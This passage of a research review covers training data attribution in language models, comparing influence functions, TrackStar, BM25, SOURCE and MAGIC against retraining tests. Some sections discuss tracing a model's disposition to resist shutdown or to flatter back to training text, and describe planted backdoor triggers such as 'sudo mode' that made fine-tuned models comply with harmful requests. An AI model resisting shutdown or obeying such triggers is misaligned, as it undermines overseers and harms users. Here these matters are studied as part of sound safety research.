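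A difference in ability is a more serious alternative explanation. A model larger than any of the four wrote the assistant's replies, and the smallest would probably never have produced most of them. If a model cannot solve a word problem, no text can have taught it to, so the scores can reflect only which words are likely. The trend would then be real but would partly reflect what small models cannot do, rather than two different ways of learning the same behavior.

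### Why researchers cite the same paper for opposite claims

Sindlinger and colleagues cite the paper as evidence both that surface structure drives influence and that influence functions find more abstract structure at larger scale, two claims that seem to conflict. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* cites it for the narrower point that influential texts share fewer words with the query in larger models. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, cite it when arguing that scores for single documents are too brittle to rely on.

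The repeated letters, the elevator clips and the sensitivity to word order all support the surface reading, as do the results for the top and bottom layers. The evidence for the abstract reading comes from the largest model, its middle layers, and queries that involve reasoning or role-play. Many later studies use small models because retraining them is feasible, so they will probably find mostly surface matches. The model in "Where's the Indirect Evidence?" has 67 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the smallest one Grosse and colleagues used.

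Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that using a single output as the query biases the results toward that output's wording. A flattering reply, for example, contains many words unrelated to flattery. They also cite earlier research in which plain keyword search matched or beat influence methods at tracing facts. On this view, some of the surface matching comes from the choice of query, so a larger model would only partly reduce it.

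### Procedures and facts in 7- and 35-billion-parameter models

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of differing ability by choosing reasoning tasks that each model could already do. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and used EK-FAC to score the influence of 5 million pretraining documents. They gave each model 40 factual questions, half of which it answered correctly, and 40 mathematical questions of types it solved at least 80% of the time. Both models calculated the slope of a line. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one also solved linear equations.

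If a model learns a procedure, a document that teaches the procedure should help with every question that uses it, whatever numbers the question contains. To test this, Ruis and colleagues correlated the 5 million scores for each pair of questions. Questions of the same mathematical type had positively correlated scores in three of the four combinations of task and model, most strongly for slopes in the larger model. Most pairs of factual questions showed no correlation. Similar wording could also have produced this result, so they repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. The correlation mostly disappeared. They think the formatting of the reasoning steps explains some of the remaining correlation.

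The influential documents differed in the same way. Ruis and colleagues found the answer in the top 500 documents for 55% of the factual questions in the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% in the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they found it only twice in the smaller model and never in the larger. Documents showing how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger.

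Ruis and colleagues attribute the drop from 55% to 30% to the larger model getting more obscure questions, such as the year a particular library opened, rather than to growing abstraction. Individual documents mattered less for reasoning than for facts, and this gap was wider in the larger model even on questions that both models received, which is a better sign that size has an effect.

The answers to the mathematical questions might be absent from the top documents because the sample did not contain them, but this is unlikely for arithmetic. A search of part of the sample found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that had not ranked in the top 500. For slopes and equations, the same search found only three such steps, so the absence of answers from the top documents is much weaker evidence that the models did not rely on them. Ruis and colleagues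 acknowledge that the models might depend on rare documents outside the sample, but consider this improbable given how relevant the top documents were.

They checked the method by retraining, but only on fine-tuning data. Removing the most influential examples from the fine-tuning set of a 7-billion-parameter model and retraining it lowered its accuracy on reasoning and reading comprehension significantly more than removing random examples or examples chosen by gradient similarity. They did not check the pretraining findings this way. Those findings also concern a modest kind of abstraction, since a document about slopes is still recognizably related to a question about slopes.

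### Influence averaged over kinds of text

If thousands of documents each contribute a little, the top of a ranking may be mostly noise. Matlin and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over categories of text. They studied OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. An existing classification of web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats gave them 576 categories, each combining a topic and a format, such as politics and documentation. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each category, about 5.7 million in all, and scored them with a gradient-based attribution method.

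Averaging removes much of the random error. If each document's score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 10,000 scores has a standard error of 0.01, so a typical influence of 0.05 becomes easy to see. Averaging does not remove errors that affect a whole category in the same way, for instance because its documents are unusually short.

Matlin and colleagues compared four sets of multiple-choice questions. SocialIQA tests reasoning about people's feelings and motives, ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, and the other two test knowledge of social science and of science and technology. The pattern of influence for SocialIQA had a correlation of at most 0.22 with the patterns for the other three, while correlations among those three reached 0.86. Literature and writing about social life helped performance on SocialIQA but hurt it on the other three, for which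 technical documentation was the most helpful format.

The most influential category for SocialIQA was an odd combination, text with literature as its topic and customer support as its format. Matlin and colleagues describe its documents as short and full of dialogue, with many first- and second-person pronouns. A category's average influence does not show how much of an ability came from it. The largest category in the corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so a rare kind of text can have a high average and still have contributed very little.

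To test the scores, the researchers made the model unlearn selected documents by training it further to do badly on them. Within each topic, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random ones. The figures below show how much more accuracy the model lost when it unlearned the influential documents, as a median over 72 comparisons for each test.

| Test | Extra loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
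|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 |
| Science and technology knowledge | 0.20 |
| Social science knowledge | 0.17 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 |

Only the SocialIQA result is convincing. The interval around the science and technology figure includes zero, the social science figure is not statistically significant, and for ARC-Challenge unlearning random documents did slightly more damage. Both sets of documents came from the same topic, so this comparison tests whether the scores can pick out important documents within a topic, but it provides little evidence about whether the differences between topics are right. Unlearning documents from a finished model also may not have the same effect as never training on them.

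Matlin and colleagues later repeated the study on two other open models with different training data. Unlearning again had a selective effect, but each model had a different map of influential categories. A developer could not assume that one model's map holds for another trained on a different corpus. *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), by Ai2, the institute that built OLMo 3, also warns against turning the results into a recipe, such as adding literature to improve social reasoning.

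### What abstraction would mean for dispositions

Ruis and colleagues traced reasoning about slopes, and Matlin and colleagues traced answering questions about feelings. Both are abilities rather than dispositions. Kowal and colleagues did trace two dispositions, evil and sycophancy, but they looked for the sources in fine-tuning data and used models of nearly the same size. The role-play queries therefore remain the closest evidence on how model size affects the kind of text that influences a disposition. If the trend extends to dispositions, a large model might learn to resist shutdown partly from stories about people struggling to survive. A developer who searched the training data for machines refusing to be switched off would find the scene with Hal but would miss survival stories like the one about the man in the desert.

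Reading the influential texts would not settle the matter either. A shared phrase is a visible reason for a text to rank highly, whereas a thematic link is much easier to imagine after the fact. Grosse and colleagues ran a separate search limited to texts that shared words with the shutdown query. The top result for the largest model was an essay in which the parts of a chronically ill person's body argue with each other. They see in it the same theme of carrying on in the face of an ending. But its high ranking might equally be an error that happens to allow an interesting interpretation, and a reader who knows what the query was about would struggle to tell which it is.

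Deleting the essay and retraining would not be a very useful test, because a text with a score of 0.1 changes the probability of a reply by only about 10%. A useful test would have to remove thousands of texts together, and someone would first have to decide which texts share the theme.

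## Whether influence scores find data known to be responsible

Researchers can avoid much of the retraining by testing an attribution method on data whose effect they already know. They plant training examples that should cause a certain output, or identify existing ones, and check whether the method ranks those examples first.

Finding the examples is a different task from predicting what their removal would do. If ten documents state the same made-up fact, removing any one may change nothing, so an accurate estimate of its leave-one-out effect would be close to zero. Yet a method fails the test unless it ranks all ten at the top. Like the linear datamodeling score, the test does not measure whether the scores are the right size. A method can even pass without using the model, by looking for documents that resemble the query.

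### Keyword search and the tracing of facts

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, fine-tuned the multilingual model mT5 on Wikipedia sentences. They looked for facts the model had learned, which they defined as those where the right answer was not among its top three guesses before fine-tuning but was its first guess afterward. An attribution method should find the sentences that state each of these facts.

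They thought influence functions would take too much computation, so they used TracIn, which compares the gradients of the query and the training example at several checkpoints and adds up the results. They also tried representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations on the two texts. Their baseline was BM25, a standard search-engine formula that, like TF-IDF, scores texts higher when they share words and doesn't use the model.

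The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over queries of a score that is 1 if the first correct text is at the top of the ranking, ½ if it is second, ⅓ if third, and so on. For TracIn and representation similarity, it shows the best version that Akyürek and colleagues found.

| Method | Real facts | Made-up facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| TracIn | 0.62 | 1.00 |
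| Representation similarity | 0.64 | 1.00 |

BM25 outperformed TracIn and representation similarity on real facts, even though the setup favored those two methods. Akyürek and colleagues tuned both of them but not BM25. To save computation, they also had the methods rank only the correct sentences and about 300 others, which was easier for TracIn and representation similarity than searching the whole training set.

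They suspected two causes. mT5 had already seen Wikipedia in pretraining, and once a model has learned a fact, its gradients on sentences that state the fact are close to zero, which they call saturation. The queries also shared many words with the correct sentences, which favors BM25. The made-up facts removed both problems because they linked invented entities, and a query might use "entity-3300" where the training text used Roman numerals. In this test, 99.5% of TracIn's top ten texts were correct, compared with 52% of BM25's.

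A better treatment of curvature does not seem to close the gap with BM25 on real facts. *DATE-LM* (2025), a set of attribution benchmarks, includes a version of the same test with ten supporting examples for each query. On Pythia 1B, BM25 placed 78% of the supporting examples in its top 50, while EK-FAC placed 13%. On Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 86% and 9%.

### Text that states a fact and text that raises confidence in it

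Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, moved the test from fine-tuning to pretraining. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text, then searched all 365 million passages for the sources of 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, turns the gradient of each text into a shorter list of numbers:

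G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V)

V is the average squared gradient of each parameter, which the optimizer already records during training. Dividing by its square root stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating. P is a random projection to 65,536 numbers. R estimates the curvature from the projected gradients of training texts and queries together, which reduces the weight of anything all the queries share, such as the wording of the question.

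The score is the cosine similarity between the training text's list and the query's. Because R^(−1/2) appears in both lists, their product contains the inverse curvature, as in the influence formula. But cosine similarity discards the magnitude of each list, so TrackStar ranks texts without estimating how much any of them changes the loss. When the magnitudes were kept, long, irrelevant passages with large gradients rose to the top, and the mean reciprocal rank in a simpler version of the method fell from 0.252 to 0.003.

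Chang and colleagues also tested whether the top-ranked texts affect the model. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single text, recorded the change in the probability of the right answer, and averaged this change over each query's top ten texts. The table shows this average and the mean reciprocal rank of the first text that states the fact, for a search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and for the full search of the web text. Gecko is a model that converts texts into numerical summaries for searching.

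| Texts chosen by | Rank score, Wikipedia | Change in probability, Wikipedia | Rank score, web text | Change in probability, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| Known to state the fact | – | +0.52% | – | – |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding text that states a fact, but the text TrackStar retrieved raised the model's confidence more than twice as much. It also raised the model's confidence more than sentences already known to state the fact did.

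Many of TrackStar's top passages supported the answer only indirectly. For facts of moderate frequency, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% mentioned at least part of one of the two names in it. For a query about where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have predicted the place from the name. For a query about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam. Other results were unrelated to the query, such as a podcast about the film *Happy Gilmore* for a query about where Cadillac was founded.

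The test of confidence probably favors gradient methods, because one small training step changes the query's loss by roughly the product of two gradients, which is close to what those methods calculate. It also measures only the effect of one more training step on a finished model. A sentence from which the model learned a fact early in training may have little further effect, and Chang and colleagues suspect this happens with the most common facts. The result therefore shows that the two kinds of text differ, but not that the model learned its facts from the more loosely related kind. The gap also narrowed as models grew and trained for longer, with TrackStar ranking text that states the fact higher.

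Small tests with planted examples can overstate how well a method finds the responsible data. TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when it had to pick out the right sentences from about 300 others for each query, but 0.001 when it had to find them among all 19.6 million sentences.

### Repetition and confident predictions

Comparisons of BM25 with gradient methods have given conflicting results, and the tests differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied one thing at a time. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on made-up facts, such as the value that an invented function always returns, so the model could only have learned each fact from the documents that stated it.

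With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK's top 50 contained fewer than 10% of them and EK-FAC's contained 45%. Adding documents that copied the query's format but described a different function reduced TRAK's score almost to zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. BM25 performed well throughout because each function had a unique name.

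Some decline is what an accurate leave-one-out estimate would produce, since each of 50 documents matters less than a single one. But Yu and colleagues showed that much of it comes from the way the score is put together. If p is the probability that the model gives to a token, the gradient of the ordinary loss equals

(1 − p) × gradient of −log(p / (1 − p))

When p is 0.99, the factor in front is 0.01, so saturation also occurs at the level of single tokens. After fine-tuning, the model confidently predicts the tokens that state the fact, so they contribute almost nothing compared with the rest of the document.

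Yu and colleagues tried dropping the factor and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, plain gradient similarity found 1% of the documents without these changes and 100% with both. With either change alone, it found no more than 35%. Dropping the factor also helped when they removed the top-ranked documents from the Wikipedia facts test and retrained, though the choice of tokens made little difference there. They could use labeled answers to decide how many tokens to keep, which a developer tracing an unknown cause would not have. They advise caution in using whole-document scores to trace emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples produces broad harmful behavior.

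### Harmful examples in Llama 2 and Mistral

Li and colleagues tested behaviors that resemble dispositions more than facts do. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral chat models on 20 harmful examples mixed with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones. They then took harmful replies from the fine-tuned models and measured the percentage for which the top-ranked training example was harmful.

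| Method | Llama 2, half harmful | Llama 2, 25% | Llama 2, 8% | Mistral, half harmful | Mistral, 25% | Mistral, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 95.0 | 29.2 | 0.1 | 82.5 | 35.0 | 21.2 |
| LiSSA | 95.0 | 40.8 | 0.3 | 82.5 | 35.0 | 21.2 |
| DataInf | 92.5 | 52.5 | 7.3 | 92.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| Representation similarity | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 100 | 98.3 | 96.0 |

For a reply that explained how to commit insider trading, LiSSA and gradient similarity gave the highest score to an explanation of linear regression that used pizzas as an example, while representation similarity gave it to instructions for identity theft.

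Picking an example at random from the 8% mix would be right 8% of the time. Two of the methods did far worse than that on Llama 2, so something besides noise pushed harmless examples to the top. One possible cause is gradient length, since the formulas that Li and colleagues used don't correct for it and Chang and colleagues found the correction essential.

Representation similarity found fewer of the harmful examples than the table suggests. At 8%, its top 20 included only about half of them for Llama 2 and 16% for Mistral. The influence methods found 10% to 14%.

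Li and colleagues found the same ranking of methods in two other tasks. In one, they planted trigger phrases such as "sudo mode" that made the model comply with harmful requests. With a single trigger, the influence methods' top-ranked example contained it 72% to 82% of the time. With five different triggers, the top-ranked example contained the right one only 16% to 43% of the time. Representation similarity scored above 95% in both cases. In the other task, the top-ranked example had to belong to the same category as the query. All the methods scored at least 94% on types of arithmetic problem. But on emotions and on sentence transformations, such as reversing the word order, the influence methods scored between 14% and 54%, while representation similarity scored between 88% and 100%.

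Li and colleagues offer three explanations:

- The approximations lose the curvature. They argue that when the Hessian has a low rank compared with its size, its damped inverse is close to the identity matrix divided by the damping, so the score reduces to gradient similarity. LiSSA and gradient similarity did give almost the same results.
- Fine-tuning does not reach a clear minimum. The accuracy of the influence methods was unstable from checkpoint to checkpoint, while that of representation similarity held steady.
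- A change in parameters is a poor guide to a change in behavior. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved Llama 2's parameters the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful kind made the model comply with most harmful requests.

The argument about rank is incomplete. A low rank means that few directions have high curvature, but training gradients tend to be large in those directions, and the identity approximation is inaccurate there. With damping of 0.1 and a curvature of 10, it gives an inverse of 10, while the correct value is about 0.1. LiSSA may have matched gradient similarity simply because Li and colleagues ran it for only 10 steps, whereas Klochkov and Liu recommend 1,000 or more for models of this size.

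The parameter distances are also a weak objection to the influence function. The formula multiplies the shift in parameters by the query gradient, so two shifts of equal length can have very different predicted effects. The instability between checkpoints is a stronger objection because it matches earlier findings in smaller networks.

### How far these failures generalize

Li and colleagues conclude that the field needs other ways to identify influential data, but their evidence is narrower. They trained only small low-rank adapters in the attention layers, so the scores cover a tiny part of each model, and they did not test EK-FAC. The *DATE-LM* and Yu results suggest that EK-FAC would not have solved every problem, but with 50 documents per fact it did much better than most other gradient methods.

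Category labels are also a questionable standard. A model might learn to reverse the words in a sentence partly from examples of other transformations, and the test would count high scores for those examples as errors. A method can also do well on the test by grouping similar texts together, as representation similarity does. The retraining by Li and colleagues supports the harmful and harmless labels, because models fine-tuned on harmless examples alone remained safe. Li and colleagues did no such check for each emotion or transformation.

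Representation similarity did badly at finding one particular fact. It was weak in every setting Yu and colleagues tested, and in *DATE-LM* it found 12% of the supporting examples for Pythia 1B and 45% for Llama 3.2 1B. It seems to work when the responsible data resemble the query in kind, as one harmful answer resembles another. It could therefore be useful for finding the source of a disposition, provided the source resembles the behavior.

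BM25 and representation similarity do not measure whether a training document caused the model's behavior. BM25 gives a document the same score whether or not the model trained on it. Representation similarity depends on the model, but it can also give a high score to text outside the training set.

### Models trained with and without a property

Sindlinger and colleagues come closest to a test with a verified cause in pretraining, because they train each model with and without the texts that contain a property. Their full and filtered models were of the GPT-2 type, with between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of training data. They tested four grammatical phenomena with pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are correct:

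- quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars")
- words such as "anymore" that need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore")
- question words that must stay with their noun ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?")
- reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself")

They kept only the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each pair, they ranked 5 million training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct sentence (guessing would give 50%) and what share of the top ten training sentences contained the phenomenon. All figures are percentages for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

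| Phenomenon | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Top ten, K-FAC | Top ten, TrackStar | Top ten, gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1 | 91.3 | 85.5 | 77.8 | 76.7 |
| Words that need a negative | 86.0 | 54.0 | 50.9 | 45.2 | 34.5 |
| Question words | 58.7 | 44.5 | 50.4 | 15.4 | 37.1 |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0 | 49.9 | 30.3 | 20.1 | 11.9 |

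These scores are respectable for searches of 5 million sentences, and K-FAC scored highest every time. But the phenomenon that was easiest to trace was also the one whose removal affected the model least. For question words and reflexives, the methods also found relevant sentences nearly as often for pairs that failed the test for having been learned from the filtered data. Part of the success on these two phenomena may therefore come from finding sentences that resemble the pairs rather than sentences that caused the model's behavior.

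For words that need a negative and for reflexives, the ranking was much worse when it used influence on the correct sentence alone, without the incorrect sentence for comparison. A developer tracing a model's disposition to its training data would likewise need a suitable contrast, such as a frank reply to compare with a flattering one.

Facts were harder to trace to training data. Sindlinger and colleagues used facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and counted a training sentence as a hit if it named both places. At most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences were hits for the model trained on general text, and at most 26% for the one trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC. Ruis and colleagues had also found that, in much larger models, EK-FAC often missed documents containing the answer.

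The low figures for facts are partly a product of the test. Filtering barely changed what the models knew, lowering accuracy from 18.8% to 15.1% on general text and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. On Wikipedia, the full model got 261 facts right that the filtered model got wrong, but the reverse happened for 158 facts. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these reversals to competition between answers, since removing "Warsaw" makes the model less likely to give it as an answer to other questions. Some reversals may also be due to chance, because they trained each model only once. If so, some of the 261 facts would have no source among the removed sentences for a method to find. The filter also removed many sentences that named only one of the two entities, and the scoring counted these as misses.

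The grammatical labels have errors too. In a hand check of 100 sentences, 38% of the sentences that the question-word filter flagged did not contain the phenomenon, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences that did.

BM25 did better than the influence methods in one case out of five, reflexives, which it found perfectly. This is unsurprising because the correct and incorrect sentences differ in a single word like "himself". It tied with the best method on question words and did worse on the other two phenomena and on facts. The result for facts does not undermine the earlier results in which keyword search did better, because comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" cancels every word except the country, so BM25 ranked any sentence about France highly. It did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues used the correct statement alone.

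Most top-ranked sentences that lacked a grammatical phenomenon were still related to it. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help, because it links "boy" with a masculine pronoun. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named only one of the fact's two entities and 19% named both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Correcting for gradient length probably favors these fragments, because a single name makes up most of the text.

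Sindlinger and colleagues regard many of these sentences as indirect evidence that the model learned from. This is plausible and fits what Chang and colleagues saw in a much larger model. But the retraining verified only the sentences that contain the property. Nobody removed the sentences about knees to see whether the model still learned to write "himself".

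## Whether influence scores predict the result of retraining

Researchers usually use the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to test whether influence scores predict the result of retraining a language model, with the loss on a query as the output to be predicted. In *MAGIC*, for example, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fine-tuned the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on 4,608 passages from Wikipedia, then repeated the fine-tuning, leaving out a different random 1% of the passages (about 46) each time. They used 50 held-out passages as queries.

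Researchers can also remove the top-ranked examples instead of random ones, which is closer to what someone tracing a behavior would do. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) took 100 test examples that a classifier got right. For each one, they removed the highest-scoring training examples and retrained the classifier, then counted how many of the 100 had become misclassified. This checks the top of the ranking but not whether the predicted effects are the right size.

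### The cost and noise of retraining

For the LDS, Bae and colleagues retrained on 100 random subsets and repeated each training run 5 to 100 times with different random choices, which takes 500 to 10,000 models per task. Hong and colleagues trained about 5,000 networks for each setting, which was practical only because the networks were tiny. *DATE-LM* calls this kind of test infeasible for larger language models. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small models or from fine-tuning.

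The repeated runs are necessary because chance differences between runs limit the score that any method can reach. Suppose the average output varies between subsets with a standard deviation of s, and the output varies between runs on the same subset with a standard deviation of σ. If researchers average R runs per subset, even a perfect prediction of the average output has an expected correlation of only about

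s / √(s² + σ²/R)

If σ is twice s, this ceiling is 0.45 with one run per subset, 0.91 with 20 and 0.98 with 100. The ceiling also falls when the subsets differ little from each other. When Bae and colleagues removed only one training example at a time, the correlations dropped sharply for every method they tested.

### Whether a better Hessian helps

Hong and colleagues found that more accurate curvature estimates generally gave a higher LDS in their digit networks. The gaps between methods narrowed as training approached convergence.

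The approximations did more harm in deeper networks. Treating layers as independent caused 9% of the total drop in LDS in the shallowest network, but about 25% in networks with a depth of four or eight. This is a concern for language models, which often have dozens of layers, though Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not transfer to transformers. The LDS also fell with depth for every method, including the exact Hessian, so more accurate curvature estimates cannot fully solve the problem.

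### SOURCE and the history of training

Even an exact Hessian describes only the point where training stopped, whereas unrolled differentiation follows the whole training run. Each time an example appears in a batch, it shifts the parameters a little, and every later step changes that shift. Along a direction with curvature λ, a step of size η multiplies the shift by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is 0.5, about a thousandth of the shift remains after ten steps, while in a flat direction almost all of it remains. The example's effect on the final parameters is the sum of what remains from all its shifts, whether or not training reached a minimum.

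The exact calculation needs the parameters at every step. The largest model on which Bae and colleagues knew of anyone doing it had 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, needs only a few saved checkpoints. It divides the run into segments, such as early, middle and late training, and treats the curvature and the average gradient as constant within each. For a segment of K steps, the pushes along a direction with curvature λ then add up to the example's gradient in that direction times

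(1 − e^(−ηKλ)) / λ

The table gives this factor for a step size of 0.1 and 100 steps, beside the factors that influence functions use.

| Curvature | Undamped influence function | SOURCE, one segment | Influence function with damping of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 9.90 |

The last two columns are close because the damping is 1/(ηK). An ordinary damped influence function is therefore nearly the same as SOURCE with a single segment. This also means the learning rate and number of steps determine the right amount of damping, which researchers otherwise have to choose by hand.

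Later segments of training partly undo the parameter changes made in earlier ones. A later segment with the same step size and length multiplies an earlier change by e^(−10λ), where λ is the curvature. This leaves 99% of the change when λ is 0.001 and almost none of it when λ is 1. SOURCE can therefore attribute a fine-tuned model's output to its pretraining data without the distance penalty that Bao and colleagues had to assume.

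Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE with EK-FAC influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and representation similarity on regression, image and text tasks. The largest model was a GPT-2 with 120 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task when each method used a single training run. With scores averaged over ten runs, it had the highest LDS on every task except one image dataset. Removing SOURCE's top-ranked examples also changed more predictions than removing those of the other methods.

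SOURCE's advantage was greatest in settings where influence functions are least applicable. In two tasks, the researchers corrupted 30% of the data and stopped training after three passes through it. SOURCE did best on these tasks, and influence functions did worse than TracIn. SOURCE also did best when the researchers trained a model on one image dataset, trained it further on another, and traced its final behavior to the first. They did not test a language model trained in stages. With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC.

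### How MAGIC differentiates through training

MAGIC does the exact calculation that SOURCE approximates. It treats the model's output as a function of the weights on the training examples, with a weight of 1 for each example in the original run, and calculates the slope with respect to every weight. To do this, it works backward through training:

1. Compute the gradient of the query with respect to the final parameters.
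2. Go back one training step, and calculate how much a little extra weight on each example in that batch would have changed the query.
3. Use the chain rule to turn the gradient with respect to the parameters after the step into a gradient with respect to those before it.
4. Repeat until the start of training, adding up each example's contributions.

The calculation also covers the optimizer's internal state, such as its running averages of past gradients, because each example affects that too. The predicted output after removing a set of examples is the original output minus the sum of their slopes. One backward pass is therefore enough to predict the effect of removing any subset, but only for one query.

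Fitting θ to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows why the training path matters. θ starts at 0, and with a step size of 0.5 each step moves it halfway toward the mean of 4, first to 2 and then to 3. In the first step, the example 1 pulls θ up by 0.125, because θ is below 1. The second step halves this effect to 0.0625, but the example now pulls θ down by 0.125, because θ is above 1. The net effect is −0.0625, so MAGIC predicts that deleting the 1 will raise the final θ by 0.0625. It actually rises by 0.047. The ordinary influence formula uses only the final θ of 3 and predicts a rise of 0.5.

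These predictions are for one particular training run. To test them, Ilyas and Engstrom set the weights of the removed examples to zero and repeated the run with the same starting parameters and data order. Any change in the output then comes from the data, so noise between runs no longer limits how accurate the predictions can be. Distributional attribution instead covers all the models that training might have produced. Ilyas and Engstrom regard the single run as the harder target, because averaging perfect predictions over many runs would perfectly predict the average, but a perfect prediction of the average would not predict each run.

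MAGIC also needs a smooth training procedure, in which doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the output. Many standard procedures are not smooth, so Ilyas and Engstrom slightly altered the optimizer for their language models. Another remedy is to start the calculation a few hundred steps into training, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned before that point.

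### MAGIC's scores on language models

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on a small image network, on GPT-2, and on Google's Gemma 2B, which they fine-tuned with an adapter on roughly 300,000 instructions. The queries for Gemma were multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge test. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues later repeated the test in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), retraining 300 models for each share of data removed. Their language model had 92 million parameters, and they fine-tuned it on 2,048 passages from simple stories.

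| Test | Model | Share removed | LDS, MAGIC | LDS, TRAK and EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Image network | 1% | 0.96 | 0.25 at best |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma 2B | 1% | 0.97 | no better than chance |
| Chen and colleagues | Image network | 1% | 0.91 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Image network | 5% | 0.78 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | 92-million-parameter language model | 1% | 0.995 | – |
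| Chen and colleagues | 92-million-parameter language model | 5% | 0.996 | – |

MAGIC also did nearly as well on GPT-2, and its predictions had the right size as well as the right ranking. The predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit them on the same plot. MAGIC's accuracy fell when they removed 20% of the data, as expected of a linear estimate.

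MAGIC's main drawback is that every query needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. For a single query on the image network, MAGIC was still faster than TRAK or EK-FAC. Fifty queries would take as long as 150 to 250 training runs, while the running time of the other two methods hardly grows with the number of queries. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC and SOURCE out of their tests because both scale poorly to many queries.

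Tracing a disposition might take fewer passes than this suggests. Chen and colleagues note that one backward pass can handle any weighted sum of queries, so a researcher could use a single pass to trace the average loss on hundreds of flattering replies. Recovering a separate score for each reply from a few passes is much harder. For 500 queries to the language model, their best method reached an LDS of 0.39 with 50 passes and 0.55 with 100, compared with 0.995 when each query had its own pass. A second method recovered the table of scores more accurately overall but had a lower LDS. This can happen because a few queries with large scores can dominate the overall error, whereas the LDS counts every query equally.

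### How much of the earlier failure was approximation error

Like the original influence function, MAGIC uses a linear approximation. Its near-perfect scores therefore show that linearization did not cause TRAK and EK-FAC to fail on the same models when 1% of the data was removed. They failed because the derivative they calculated was not the derivative of the actual training run. Bae, Ng and colleagues likewise found, in the paper that introduced the PBRF, that linearization contributes little to the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining when the removal is small.

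But the comparison exaggerates the weakness of the older methods. TRAK and EK-FAC do not model the data order or the starting parameters, yet the test scored them against a single run in which both were fixed. The two methods improved considerably when Bae and colleagues averaged scores over ten runs and measured average outputs. Some of the gap between 0.97 and chance therefore comes from the difference in targets rather than from errors in calculation, but Ilyas and Engstrom did not measure how much.

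One specific error is assuming the wrong optimizer. Most methods that follow the training run assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which scales the step for each parameter by its recent gradients. Removing an example therefore changes the scaling as well as the gradient. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived scores that account for this and tested them by removing one example from one training step and repeating the rest of the run unchanged. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and actual effects.

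| Model | Learning rate | Assuming gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
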